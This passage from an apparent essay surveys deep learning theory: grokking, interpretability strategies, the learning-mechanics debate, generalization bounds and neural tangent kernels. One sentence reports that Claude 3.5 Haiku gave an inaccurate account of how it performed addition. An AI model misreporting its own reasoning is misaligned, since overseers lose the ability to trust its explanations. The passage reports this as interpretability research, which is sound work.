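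To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one network, so that a photograph might be paired with the caption of a different one. They repeated this many times, searching for the best layers each time, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled pairs produced. The convergence in global measures largely disappeared. Networks still agreed significantly about which inputs are nearest neighbours, but they did not agree on the distances between those neighbours. Chance agreement about neighbours is low. With 10 neighbours among 1,001 inputs, unrelated networks would agree on 1 percent.

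There is good evidence that networks share some local structure, but much less evidence that they converge on a single representation of the world. Networks can also share structure without sharing a mechanism. For example, Clock and Pizza networks both place numbers on circles, so comparing the circles could not show whether the networks add in the same way.

Grokking is the best case to study for laws about how mechanisms form. Nanda and colleagues measured throughout training how well the network did with only the five frequencies it ended up using, and how well it did without them. During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized the training pairs and did not use those frequencies. From 1,400 to 9,400, it gradually came to rely on them, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. It then shed the memorized answers, and the test loss dropped. The sudden improvement therefore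 followed a long, gradual change.

Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters during training. Their networks did not grok without it or some other form of regularization. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) develops this into a competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one, in which weight decay favors the circuit that can produce confident answers with smaller parameters. Memorizing more examples takes larger parameters, but a general algorithm doesn't need larger parameters to handle more examples, so the network should end up using the general algorithm only when the training set is large enough.

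Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, show that the size of the parameters cannot fully explain grokking. They took a network that had grokked, kept the 40 percent of its connections with the largest parameters, reset these to their starting values and trained again. Test accuracy then rose almost together with training accuracy. Full networks with equally small parameters did not generalize faster, and neither did networks that standard methods had thinned to the same size. It evidently matters which connections remain, but the researchers used a finished network to choose them, so the experiment does not explain how ordinary training finds them.

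Researchers also have some evidence about which of several possible mechanisms a network will learn. In the permutation task, two kinds of matrix have the same size, but networks learn one much more often. Wu and colleagues found that the kind learned more often needs at least 5 points, and therefore 25 hidden units, while the other needs 10 points and 100 units. Across all the kinds of matrix, networks more often learned those that needed fewer points.

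These findings are more useful for explanation than for prediction. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when a sudden improvement will occur, and singular learning theory's account of such changes is still a conjecture for ordinary training.

**Definitions of a feature.** A theory built from internal parts needs to define what counts as a part. For the permutation task, Wu and colleagues state exactly what a unit must compute to fit their account, and prove that any unit with both properties described in the earlier papers meets this definition. They could do this because mathematicians had already worked out the structure of the task.

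Language has no such ready-made structure. Researchers commonly treat a feature of a language model as a direction in the space of its internal activity, and train sparse autoencoders to find directions that are rarely active. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) retrained one large autoencoder for the language model Llama 3 8B from a different random start, and only about 30 percent of its features reappeared. The features can still be useful, but this result makes it hard to regard them as the model's natural units.

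### Large language models and the split over full explanation

Small networks give researchers advantages that they lose with language models. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* lists three: access to every possible input, a complete mathematical basis for describing what the network computes, and a relatively small model. Nanda and colleagues report that their analysis took a great deal of manual work.

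In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic approximated the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku with sparse features and traced how these features influenced one another on individual prompts. This is one of the most detailed attempts to explain the algorithms of a commercial language model. To add 36 and 59, the model combined a path that estimated the rough size of the sum with another that worked out its last digit. When asked how it had found the answer, the model instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, so its explanation was not reliable evidence of the algorithm it had used.

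Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen and colleagues replaced part of a smaller language model with sparse features, and the modified model chose the same next token as the original about half the time. Neither figure measures how much of a model's behavior researchers understand. The first depends on which prompts they tried, and the modified model can choose the same token as the original even if nobody can interpret its features.

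Explaining single prompts may also be much easier than explaining a whole model. In Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's bound for GPT-2 Small, few features were active at a time, but the whole text sample required almost the entire dictionary.

Researchers disagree about what to do next. Neel Nanda, who led the modular-addition study, later led the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he and his colleagues explain that the team has turned away from complete reverse engineering. The team now picks concrete problems, including some in auditing models for safety, and judges methods by measurable results on them. Earlier that year, it had reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple classifiers at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

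Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the goal of full explanation in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He and his colleagues have trained transformers in which most parameters are zero, so that the circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation mark in code, are small enough to follow. These models need far more computation than ordinary ones of the same ability, and understanding them does not explain the networks that people use.

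A targeted tool can succeed without a complete account of the network, so the kind of progress Nanda's team wants would not by itself produce a theory. Those who seek a full explanation can reply that a partial account cannot rule out the rest of the network doing something else on untested inputs. But work on small networks suggests that a full account is unlikely soon, since researchers were still disputing how a one-layer network does modular addition almost three years after the first detailed explanation.

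## The doubt that a general theory is possible or needed

Many people who build or study neural networks do not expect a general theory, and the long dispute over a one-layer network gives them little reason to change their minds. Simon and colleagues reply to several of the skeptics' arguments. In April 2026 Lawrence Chan, who works on AI alignment, responded to their paper in *Quick Paper Review*, posted as LawrenceC. He earlier did research on mechanistic interpretability, according to a biography from METR, which evaluates AI systems. He thinks the paper makes a better case that there will be some theory than that the theory will be broad or useful.

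### Decades without a theory

In 1995 the statistician Leo Breiman asked why networks with so many parameters don't overfit, and why training doesn't get stuck in solutions that fit the training data but fail on new examples. After three decades of work, able researchers still don't agree on an answer to either question. Perhaps no answer is general enough to count as a theory. The random-label experiment of 2016 added to this doubt. In *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, Chan blames the experiment for destroying the optimism of the time, though he admits that his title exaggerates.

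Simon and colleagues reply that the networks most in need of explanation are recent. Nobody in 1995 could have fitted a scaling law to 400 language models. Theorists can now test a guess quickly by experiment, and the field has drawn in physicists, mathematicians and neuroscientists. They also point out that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. This last point is weak, because people searching for a theory that doesn't exist could say the same.

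Jamie Simon and Daniel Kunin, the paper's first two authors, discussed the delay in an interview for Imbue's *learning mechanics*. (Imbue is an AI company that funds Simon's research.) Simon attributed it to the classical theory having taken shape before modern deep learning, when theorists had no reason to expect to deal with the details of training and of real data. *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'* more harshly criticizes the classical work's assumptions, limits, metrics and objectives, but still expects a useful theory, probably one that builds on singular learning theory. If these diagnoses are right, the long failure is strong evidence against the classical approach but much weaker evidence against other approaches.

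Chan supplied some of the best evidence against the argument from failure. He partly retracted his review in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. He had attributed the rule for reusing a narrow network's learning rate in a wide one to the genius of one researcher, Greg Yang. On rereading the literature, he found that Yang had built on earlier work at Google Brain about how signals pass through a network before training. In an infinitely wide network with random weights, the inputs to the units in each layer follow a bell curve, so a theorist can calculate their spread from the spread in the layer before. Yang extended this kind of calculation to training.

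Chan now accepts that at least one tradition in the field has made cumulative progress and that its predictions have held up in practice. He still considers the strong claim far from established. By the strong claim he means a theory that explains why stochastic gradient descent generalizes, why particular architectures work and which features a network learns.

### From solvable models to language models

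Theorists have two main kinds of solvable model, and each leaves out something essential. Deep linear networks have realistic interactions between layers but can represent only linear functions. Kernel methods, which describe one infinite-width limit, can learn nonlinear functions, but their internal representations never change. Simon told Imbue that he wants a model that combines the two. He thinks even a shallow version of the simplest ordinary network is too complicated to follow from the start of training to the end. He said a typical large language model has about 100 layers, each about 10,000 units wide.

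Simon and colleagues accept that it will take considerable time to work up to language models. In the near term, they hope for "local theories", which explain one part of the training process without explaining the whole model. Their examples are scaling laws, rules for setting hyperparameters as models grow, some optimizers and a method for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data. They also argue that finding the right basic objects helps people who study larger ones, much as knowing that matter consists of atoms helps every other science.

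This answers the claim that theory is useless until it covers a whole language model, but not the claim that no theory ever will. The local theories might never combine into a general one, and Simon says only that he and his co-authors hope and believe they will within a decade or so.

A related objection is that people care about what a model does, such as whether it lies, and that laws about gradients are too remote from this to help. Simon and colleagues reply by adding psychology, the study of a model's capabilities and goals, to their comparison with physics and biology. They expect all three levels to be necessary. Chan responds that if learning mechanics leaves the other levels to other fields, it isn't meant to be a theory of all of deep learning, and would fall short of the paper's title even if it succeeded. He sees no hope that it will identify the algorithm that any given network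 has learned, let alone serve as a rigorous tool for auditing one.

Part of this disagreement is about words. Simon and colleagues define their theory as one that characterizes "important properties and statistics" of training and of trained networks, and they say they don't want it to describe everything. Chan judges it by what the paper's title promises. But his claim about algorithms is too strong. Kunin and Simon studied networks that start with weights close to zero. The loss of such a network falls in steps, and they described training as a procedure that adds one feature at a time. They used this framework to prove why the sine and cosine waves that interpretability researchers had found in modular arithmetic should appear.

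So a theory of training can sometimes derive what a network learns. But modular arithmetic is an easy case, because mathematicians already know which features suit it. Kunin hopes the same approach will work for tasks where nobody knows the features in advance, but Chan's objection still applies to language models.

### Which results engineers use

Engineers made most of their progress in deep learning without a theory to explain it. The Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM) introduced a panel on the relevance of theory by crediting advances such as machine translation to more computing power and clever heuristics. In the Imbue interview, Imbue co-founder Josh Albrecht says that over the past five or ten years theory has had a reputation among practitioners as "kind of useless or pointless". Simon and colleagues reply that steam engines came before thermodynamics, which went on to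 explain much more than engines. That is a reason to want a theory for its own sake, but it doesn't show that engineers need one.

Their better reply is that trial and error works while trials are cheap, but a team can't train its largest model ten times to compare settings. Simon compares the problem to building a large bridge, where engineers first test a small model of the bridge and need to know which measurements will carry over to the full-size one. The table lists the results that either side puts forward as useful.

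| Result | Use | Origin | Evidence that engineers use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws | Choosing model size, forecasting loss | Curves fitted to training runs | DeepMind's and OpenAI's own papers |
| Learning-rate transfer | Tuning on a small model before training a large one | Infinite-width theory | Conflicting second-hand accounts |
| Optimizers such as Muon | Faster, more stable training | Designs that theory suggested | Muon consistently beats plain stochastic gradient descent on language models, according to Simon and colleagues |
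| Data attribution | Tracing behaviour to training examples | The neural tangent kernel, a measure of how training on one input changes the output on another | A published method |
| Sparse autoencoders | Finding features inside a model | Toy models of how networks store features | In production at one or more leading laboratories, according to Chan |

The evidence is strongest for scaling laws, but DeepMind and OpenAI fitted theirs to earlier runs rather than deriving them from the training process. Simon deliberately widens the word "theory" to include this kind of work. He says that large companies have big teams that measure how the best settings change with scale, and that when they find a clean exponent, a theorist can often explain it. Theory already guides the industry's most expensive decisions by that definition, but mostly doesn't by the definition in his own paper, which requires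 a derivation from first principles.

Learning-rate transfer is the better test, because theorists did derive it. Simon says engineers used it a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that in various forms it has become part of how people think about scaling up. Chan says engineers have told him that academic theories of this kind have not been useful in practice for language models. Simon gave no source, and Chan did not name the engineers. The disagreement can't be resolved from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which leaves out the training method. Both men could be right if engineers adopted the rule and later replaced it with versions based on their own measurements.

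Chan also argues that engineers could have found the rule without the heavy mathematics, by experiment or by a rough calculation on a toy model. Yang himself published such a calculation, using a network of linear layers. Rederiving a known answer is easier than finding it, so Yang's calculation doesn't show that anyone would have found the rule without the theory. The calculation is also an example of what Simon and colleagues mean by learning mechanics, so Chan's argument is an objection to elaborate theory more than to theory in general.

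His favourite example supports the same reading. In a reply to a comment on the review, he says that toy models of superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has units, have arguably been more productive than all of deep learning theory, because they led to sparse autoencoders. These toy models are far simpler than Yang's theorems, but they are still theory. The autoencoders' achievements are also open to question, since Google DeepMind's team found them worse than simple classifiers at detecting harmful requests.

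The optimizers show that a theoretical idea can be useful before anyone has a theory of why it works. Simon and colleagues count them among the successes of theory, but also list as an open problem why some optimizers, including Muon, work better than others.

Chan also complains that learning mechanics mainly recovers what experimenters already knew. This fairly describes most of the field. Theorists explained the edge of stability, for example, only after experimenters had found it. An exception is what theorists learned from the central flow about how RMSProp's oscillations speed up training. Albrecht, whose company pays for some of this research, admits that the research might yield only a 10 percent gain in efficiency, but he also thinks it might show that engineers have been building networks in entirely the wrong way.

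### Whether there is a short explanation to find

In the same exchange of comments, Chan asks why anyone should assume that the success of large models has an adequate explanation. This may be the hardest argument to answer, and Simon and colleagues do not include it in their list of objections. Yet one of their footnotes supports it. They invite the reader to write down a function that tells dogs from cats using pixel values, and remark that people invented deep learning because such functions are hard to express. If the function had a short description, engineers could have programmed it directly. A trained network may work because it has absorbed a vast number of small regularities that no principle summarizes.

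The descriptions researchers have written down so far are long. A language model with a billion parameters, rounded to 4 bits each as in the work on generalization bounds, takes up 500 megabytes, about as much as the text of several hundred novels. A shorter description may exist, but nobody could learn much from reading this one. *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* also expresses a strong suspicion that no full theory of deep learning exists. It argues that deep learning is in some ways closer to teaching a student a skill than to fitting a statistical model, although the mathematics and code are nearly the same as for model fitting. Few people would expect a compact theory of everything a student learns.

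*Thoughts on Learning Mechanics* replies by appealing to universality. If networks with different architectures learn similar functions, then what they learn can't depend on all their details, so their complexity is not irreducible. Kunin makes a similar point in the Imbue interview, citing two diffusion models that were trained on different datasets but generated the same image from the same noise. Without such similarities, he says, every model would need its own theory. Albrecht adds that the datasets must be broadly alike, since a model trained only on red pictures can't generate the same images as one trained only on blue ones.

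Universality is good evidence that a theory could cover many networks. It is weaker evidence that the theory would be short, because two networks may match because both capture the same very complicated pattern in the data. Some theorists therefore want to study the data instead of the networks, and Simon and colleagues think a theory will require studying both.

Some properties of networks already have short laws, so the sceptical argument can't apply to every question about deep learning. A formula with five constants describes the losses of hundreds of language models, and full-batch training holds the sharpness near 2/η in many kinds of network. The argument is much more convincing when applied to how a large model tells dogs from cats than to its average loss.

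### Whether AI systems will do the work first

Even if a theory exists, people may have little reason to spend their careers looking for it if AI systems will soon be able to find it faster. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful and will become more so, that breakthroughs are more likely to come from people working with AI than from AI alone, and that AI safety will need some human oversight, and a theory that people can understand would help with that oversight.

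Chan finds this the weakest of their responses, largely because he doubts that present work is useful. The first reply does depend on whether it is. The second is a forecast, and some of the paper's other arguments count against it. Simon and colleagues are optimistic about theory because nothing in a network is hidden and experiments are cheap, quick and easy to repeat. Those conditions would also suit an AI system that writes and runs its own experiments. AI agents already do much of the programming at some companies. According to the host of the Imbue interview, Albrecht runs about 100 agents in parallel and ships about 50,000 lines of code a week.

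Writing code and proving theorems are only part of the work, however. An AI system that can prove difficult theorems would help most where theorists already have a precise statement to prove. Several of the open problems that Simon and colleagues list still lack one. These include which notion of complexity (if any) training minimizes, what a feature is, and in what sense two networks have similar representations. On the last problem, Simon considers the choice of measure more important than the answer. An AI system might propose good definitions too, but a correct proof would not be enough to show that they were good. They would also have to yield accurate predictions about networks that weren't used to choose them.

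The third reply is the only one that would still hold if AI systems did all of this better than people. It supports having a theory that people can read, but not the claim that people must discover it. People would still have to check what the AI systems produced. A computer can verify a formal proof, but someone has to judge whether its assumptions fit the network in question. For example, the standard convergence proofs for gradient descent are correct but don't apply to networks that train at the edge of stability.

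## Whether a tight bound explains why networks generalize

An ordinary test on held-out data gives a tighter bound on error than most theorems about trained networks. With 10,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true error at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured one, with 95 percent confidence, since √(ln 20 / 20,000) = 0.012. The small Inception network in the random-label experiment got 14.25 percent of its test images wrong when trained on the true labels, so its bound is about 15.5 percent. For the same architecture trained on random labels, the bound is 91.4 percent. Both bounds are tight, but the same calculation produces them, and it doesn't explain why only one of the networks generalized. It also gives no way to predict the error of a wider network, or of the same network trained on twice as much data.

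A tight bound is therefore not enough to explain generalization. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, want a bound to work as a scientific theory does, by predicting how learning algorithms behave under a wide range of conditions. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, argue that a satisfactory theory must lie between two extremes. One is held-out testing, whose result depends on every detail of the learned parameters and the data. The other is the classical capacity bounds, which ignore almost all of those details and wrongly predict the effects of width and depth. A theory in between would give up some precision so that it depends on fewer details.

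Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, list four conditions that a bound should meet to explain why networks generalize. It should be small, apply to the trained network without modification, vary with width and depth as the actual gap between training and test error does, and grow with the share of random labels in the training data. No bound they knew of met all four. They add that a bound should also shrink as the training set grows, at the same rate as the actual error.

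### Bounds that grow with more data

Nagarajan and Kolter tested this last condition on networks with five layers of 1,024 units, trained on handwritten digits. With m training examples, the test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43), but two of the leading bounds on it rose at least as fast as m^(0.68). With 16 times as much data, the error would fall to about 30 percent of its earlier value while the bounds grew more than sixfold. The bounds contain quantities that increase with the amount of data, such as the distance the parameters move during training, so improving the constants would not stop the bounds from growing. The problem was less severe when training used larger batches.

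Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that the problem with these bounds was uniform convergence, a technique nearly all of them use to cover every function in a class at once. After the random-label experiment, theorists had tried to improve such bounds by narrowing the class to functions that gradient descent reaches. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed examples in which even the narrowest possible class gives a useless bound.

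One of them is a linear classifier with labels of +1 and −1. Each input has a signal part, which reveals the label, and a very large number of random noise coordinates. The weights start at zero, and training adds each input, multiplied by its label, to them. The signal accumulates in the weights, but so does the noise from every training example. The table shows the contributions to the output for inputs whose correct label is +1, so a positive output is correct. There are 1,000 training examples and a million noise coordinates.

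| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | usually between −2 and 2 | positive |
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The classifier gets almost every new example right, but it would get every example wrong in a copy of its training set with the noise reversed. Because the noise is symmetric around zero, this reversed set is exactly as likely as the original. A uniform convergence bound can exclude a few unlucky datasets, but they must be the same ones for every classifier. Each classifier has a different bad dataset, so most of the bad datasets remain. The bound must therefore cover a classifier with a true error near zero and a measured error of 100 percent, which means its limit on the gap between the two can't be much below 100 percentage points.

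Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network they trained in the usual way. It had 100,000 hidden units and learned to distinguish points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.1. Its test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 examples. They then moved each training point to the nearest place on the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all of the new points, even though this new dataset was as likely to be drawn as the original.

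As *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains, a particular algorithm may generalize on a particular source of data even where uniform convergence fails. This doesn't contradict the standard theorem that makes uniform convergence necessary for learning, because that theorem is about whether a problem can be learned at all. The negative result covers only two-sided bounds, though Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds have the same problem in their examples. It also leaves open whether uniform convergence could work for networks trained with explicit regularization such as weight decay.

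### Bounds on a simpler surrogate

One way around the problem is to prove a bound for a simpler surrogate and then show that the original network behaves like it. In the linear example, the surrogate keeps the signal weights and sets the noise weights to zero. This leaves so few parameters that ordinary bounds are tight for the surrogate, and its predictions match the original's on almost every new input. Bazinet and colleagues used the same strategy for unaltered networks, with a second network as the surrogate.

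Nagarajan and Kolter had considered such a surrogate and thought that its bound would not fully explain why the original classifier generalizes, because it leaves open why the surrogate and the original agree on new inputs. Uniform convergence cannot explain that agreement in their example, but an average-case argument can, since two random directions in a million dimensions are almost perpendicular and the noise weights therefore barely affect a new input. For real networks, Bazinet and colleagues had to measure the disagreement on fresh images, so that part of their guarantee is another held-out test.

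Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that large networks in general learn a simple function plus many tiny fluctuations specific to their training data. Compressing or randomizing a network may remove the fluctuations, which would explain why the informative bounds mostly apply to altered networks. Nagarajan later set aside complexity measures and estimated generalization very precisely using unlabelled data.

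### Whether the measures rank networks correctly

A bound that is far too large might still explain something if it rises and falls with the real generalization gap. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* on more than 10,000 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. They varied the batch size, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay, optimizer and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). For each network they calculated 40 complexity measures, quantities that should be lower when the gap is smaller. Some came from bounds and others from experiments.

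Each measure was scored with Kendall's τ, which is the share of network pairs the measure puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. A measure that orders 80 percent of pairs correctly scores 0.6, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.

A measure can score well for the wrong reason. One that only recorded a network's depth, and guessed between networks of equal depth, would have scored 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore also compared networks that differed in only one of seven settings, and averaged the results over the seven. On this average, the depth measure scored only 0.11.

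Measures related to sharpness, including some from PAC-Bayes bounds, predicted the generalization gap best overall. Training speed and gradient noise also helped predict it. Many measures based on parameter size did badly. One of the worst was a bound that multiplies together the maximum factor by which each layer can stretch its input. This bound had a strong negative correlation with the gap, so networks with a larger bound tended to generalize better.

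Dziugaite and colleagues objected that averages hide failures. They repeated the test with 24 measures and more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments on the same two kinds of image, varying width, depth, learning rate and training set size. They judged each measure by its worst result across the experimental settings, reasoning that a theory is only as strong as its weakest part. By this standard, no measure did better than a coin toss. For every measure, at least one change of settings led it to predict the wrong direction for the gap every time.

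The failures differed from one setting to another.

| What changed between the networks | How well the measures predicted the effect |
|---|---|
| Size of the training set | Most were reliable |
| Width or depth | All had difficulty, though some PAC-Bayes measures were reliable in a large share of cases |
| Learning rate | Measures based on parameter size did better than the others |

Under the worst-case score, one bad setting can outweigh hundreds of good ones. But Dziugaite and colleagues don't expect a theory to hold everywhere, and they use a linear classifier to show why its scope matters. The classifier chooses the boundary that leaves the widest margin between two classes. The classical bound is enough to explain why it generalizes when there are many more examples than dimensions. If the classifier does equally well as the number of dimensions grows, the wide margin may explain that,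 but the classical bound can't.

A third bound for the same classifier depends on the size of its weights. Halving all the weights after training halves the bound but doesn't change any predictions. The size of the weights therefore can't be what makes the classifier generalize, even where the bound tracks the error well. The measures that did best in the ranking tests may also track the error without explaining it. *Position* (2025) argues that many generalization measures are fragile.

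### A limit on what any bound can do

Gastpar and colleagues asked whether so many bounds are loose only because their proofs are imperfect. They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every source of data. In their first theorem, they prove that a bound calculated only from the training set, the learned function and the class of functions it came from cannot be uniformly tight for an overparameterized model. Overparameterized here means roughly that the data do not determine which function is correct.

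For example, suppose a network is flexible enough to give 1,000 images any combination of two labels, and it trains on 500 of them and fits them perfectly. In one case, the algorithm always outputs the same function, which happens to be the true labelling, so the true error is zero. In another, the algorithm picks one of the many functions that fit, independently of the true labels of the other 500 images. It then gets about half of those wrong, which is an error of 25 percent over the whole set. The training set and the learned function could be the same in both cases, so any single estimate of the error based only on these must be wrong by at least 12.5 percentage points in one of them.

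Gastpar and colleagues prove that this failure can be common. When the number of training examples is at most half the largest number of inputs that the model can label in every possible way, any such estimate fails for at least 49 percent of the combinations of algorithm and data source in their construction.

Knowing the algorithm helps, but their second theorem shows that if an algorithm learns certain rich families of functions well, no bound can be tight for it on every source of data. In one example with 11 labels, the learned function is either perfect or wrong on about 91 percent of inputs. Even with a complete description of the algorithm, nobody can tell which with more than about 60 percent reliability, where a coin toss would give 50 percent. The example uses an artificial family of functions from modular arithmetic, but the result applies to at least some neural networks, because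 some can provably learn related functions by stochastic gradient descent.

The theorems allow a bound to be tight for a particular algorithm on a particular kind of data, and they don't imply that a particular bound is loose for a particular network. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that theorists state which data sources or algorithms a bound is meant for, and they acknowledge that others may not consider uniform tightness important.

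There is a good argument for not requiring a bound to be tight in every case. A description-length bound is very loose when the true labelling has no pattern and the algorithm outputs it anyway, as in the first case with 1,000 images. No engineer will ever meet that case, and the bound can still be tight for a network that has learned a simple pattern from photographs, which anyone can check by calculating it. But whether the bound is tight then depends on a fact about photographs and training that the theorem does not supply.

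### Wilson's defence of the bounds

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, thinks existing bounds explain most of what people find puzzling. He disagrees with a common view, expressed in the review *Deep learning* (2021), that "a fundamentally new principle appears to be at work". In his account, a good learning method can allow any function, however complicated, provided it prefers simple ones among those that fit the data. He calls this preference a soft inductive bias.

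Wilson's main example is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty that grows with the power of x. If the penalty doubles with each power, a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the loss on the x term and 32,768 on the x¹⁵ term, so the model uses high powers only when lower powers fit the data poorly. Wilson fitted this kind of fifteenth-order polynomial to three problems of different complexity. It did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalized fifteenth-order polynomial at every training set size. A version with powers up to 150 fit structured data sensibly and could also fit pure noise exactly, much like the networks in the random-label experiment.

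A Gaussian process, an older statistical method, reproduced another part of that experiment. It fitted partly mislabelled CIFAR-10 images perfectly, and its test accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose. In double descent, the test error falls, rises and then falls again as the number of parameters increases. Wilson reproduced this too, with a linear model, so none of these behaviours is peculiar to neural networks.

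Wilson argues that PAC-Bayes and description-length bounds, both decades old, formally account for why networks generalize. These bounds penalize the complexity of the learned function rather than the size of the class it came from. Zhang and colleagues had written that nobody had found a precise measure by which large trained networks are simple, and Wilson proposes compressed size as that measure.

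Wilson makes a convincing case that a perfect fit to noisy data is compatible with good generalization. His polynomial, however, is biased toward simple functions because he wrote a penalty that favors them. Nobody writes such a penalty for a neural network, so its bias needs an explanation. Wilson reports that larger networks often compress to a smaller size after training than smaller ones do. He suggests that adding parameters greatly increases the volume of flat solutions, which are easier to compress, so training is more likely to find one. He cites experiments in which researchers drew parameters at random until a network fit its training data. These networks generalized about as well as ones trained by stochastic gradient descent, which suggests that the bias doesn't depend on the learning rule. Even so, he says it is an open question why larger models compress better.

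Finzi and colleagues, including Wilson and Kolter, make a similar admission about language models. They estimate the information in a model from its training curve, and say that this "falls short of explaining why the complexity is low". They also argue that larger models tolerate rounding better because the loss curves strongly in only a few directions of parameter space and is nearly flat in the rest, a pattern they measured but could not explain.

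These bounds therefore explain generalization only if the trained network compresses well. They still explain more than a held-out test does, because they connect good performance to a property that researchers can measure without new examples. To complete the explanation, researchers would have to derive the network's compressibility from the architecture, the learning rule and the data.

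## Exact theorems about unrealistic networks

For infinitely wide networks, which nobody can build, theorists can derive the trained function from the architecture, the learning rule and the data. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that as the layers of an ordinary network grow towards infinite width, training becomes equivalent to an older statistical method whose result has an exact formula. Researchers have since compared this result with real networks in great detail, so it is a good test of how much realism theorists can give up for rigor.

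### From a network to a kernel

When training raises a network's output on one input, the output on other inputs changes too, because they share parameters. The neural tangent kernel measures this effect for a pair of inputs:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ) · ∇f(x′; θ)

Here ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters, and the dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding the results. If the output on x′ is too low by e, and the loss is half the squared error, a small step of gradient descent on that example raises the output on x by η K(x, x′) e.

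In the two-parameter example f(x) = θ₁x + θ₂x², the gradient is (x, x²), so K(x, x′) = xx′ + x²x′². This gives K(2, 2) = 20 and K(5, 2) = 110. Whenever training raises the output at x = 2 by 1, it therefore raises the output at x = 5 by 5.5. Raising the output at x = 2 from 0 to the correct answer, 6, brings the output at x = 5 to 33, the same value that gradient descent reached by changing the parameters. For any number of training examples, and an output that starts at zero, the formula is

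f(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y

where K is the table of kernel values for all pairs of training examples, k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each of them, and y lists the correct answers. This is kernel regression.

The formula works here because the function is linear in its parameters, so its gradients never change. A network's gradients change as it learns. Theorists can still replace the network with its linearization, the straight-line approximation at the starting parameters θ₀:

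f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The approximation is good only while the parameters stay close to θ₀. Jacot and colleagues proved that the parameters of very wide networks stay close enough under the usual scaling, which divides the sum entering each unit by the square root of its number of inputs.

A small network without nonlinearities shows why. Let f(x) = (1/√m) Σ pᵢqᵢx, with m hidden units. Every pᵢ starts at 1. Half of the qᵢ start at 1 and half at −1, so the output starts at zero. The table shows what happens when gradient descent with very small steps trains the network to output 2 at x = 1.

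| Hidden units | Growth of the weights that increase | Growth of the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55% | 41% |
| 100 | 10% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.02% |

In a wider network, more weights push the output in the right direction, so each has to change less. The kernel is an average over all the units, so it hardly changes either. By the law of large numbers, this average is also nearly the same whichever random weights the network starts with.

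### What the theorem delivered

Once the kernel is fixed, theorists can calculate the whole course of training. With squared loss, the errors on the training examples split into independent patterns. Each pattern shrinks as exp(−λt), where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue of the kernel table. By time 5, a pattern with λ = 1 has shrunk to 0.7 percent of its starting size, while one with λ = 0.1 is still at 61 percent. Jacot and colleagues saw this as a reason to stop training early, which leaves the slow patterns unlearned.

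The result also explains why training succeeds in these networks. The loss is a complicated function of the parameters but a bowl-shaped function of the outputs. If every λ is positive, the training loss must fall to zero. Jacot and colleagues proved that this condition holds for inputs on a sphere and most common nonlinearities. The kernel doesn't depend on the labels, so the proof covers random labels as well as real ones, which is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that networks could fit both.

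Simon and colleagues report that theorists can accurately calculate the average test error of kernel regression from the kernel and the structure of the data. The theory of infinitely wide networks is therefore rigorous, quantitative and derived from the training process, so it meets most of the standards that people have proposed.

The theorems about finite networks require enormous widths. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, gave the first proof that a fully trained network of finite width makes nearly the same predictions as kernel regression. One step of the proof requires a width of about L⁶/ε⁴, where L is the number of hidden layers and ε sets the permitted error in the kernel. With five hidden layers and ε = 0.1, that is about 160 million units per layer, ignoring a constant and a logarithmic factor. Simon put the width of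 a typical large language model at about 10,000. The width in the proof is sufficient but may not be necessary, so only experiments could show whether networks of ordinary width behave like their kernels.

### Kernels against trained networks

Arora and colleagues found a way to calculate the kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network exactly, and compared it with trained networks on CIFAR-10. To make the comparison fair, they trained the networks without extra techniques such as data augmentation. The table gives test accuracy in percent. "Pooling" means the network averages each feature over the whole image before the last layer.

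| Layers | Plain network | Its kernel | Network with pooling | Its kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97 | 64.47 | 63.81 | 70.47 |
| 4 | 60.20 | 65.52 | 80.93 | 75.93 |
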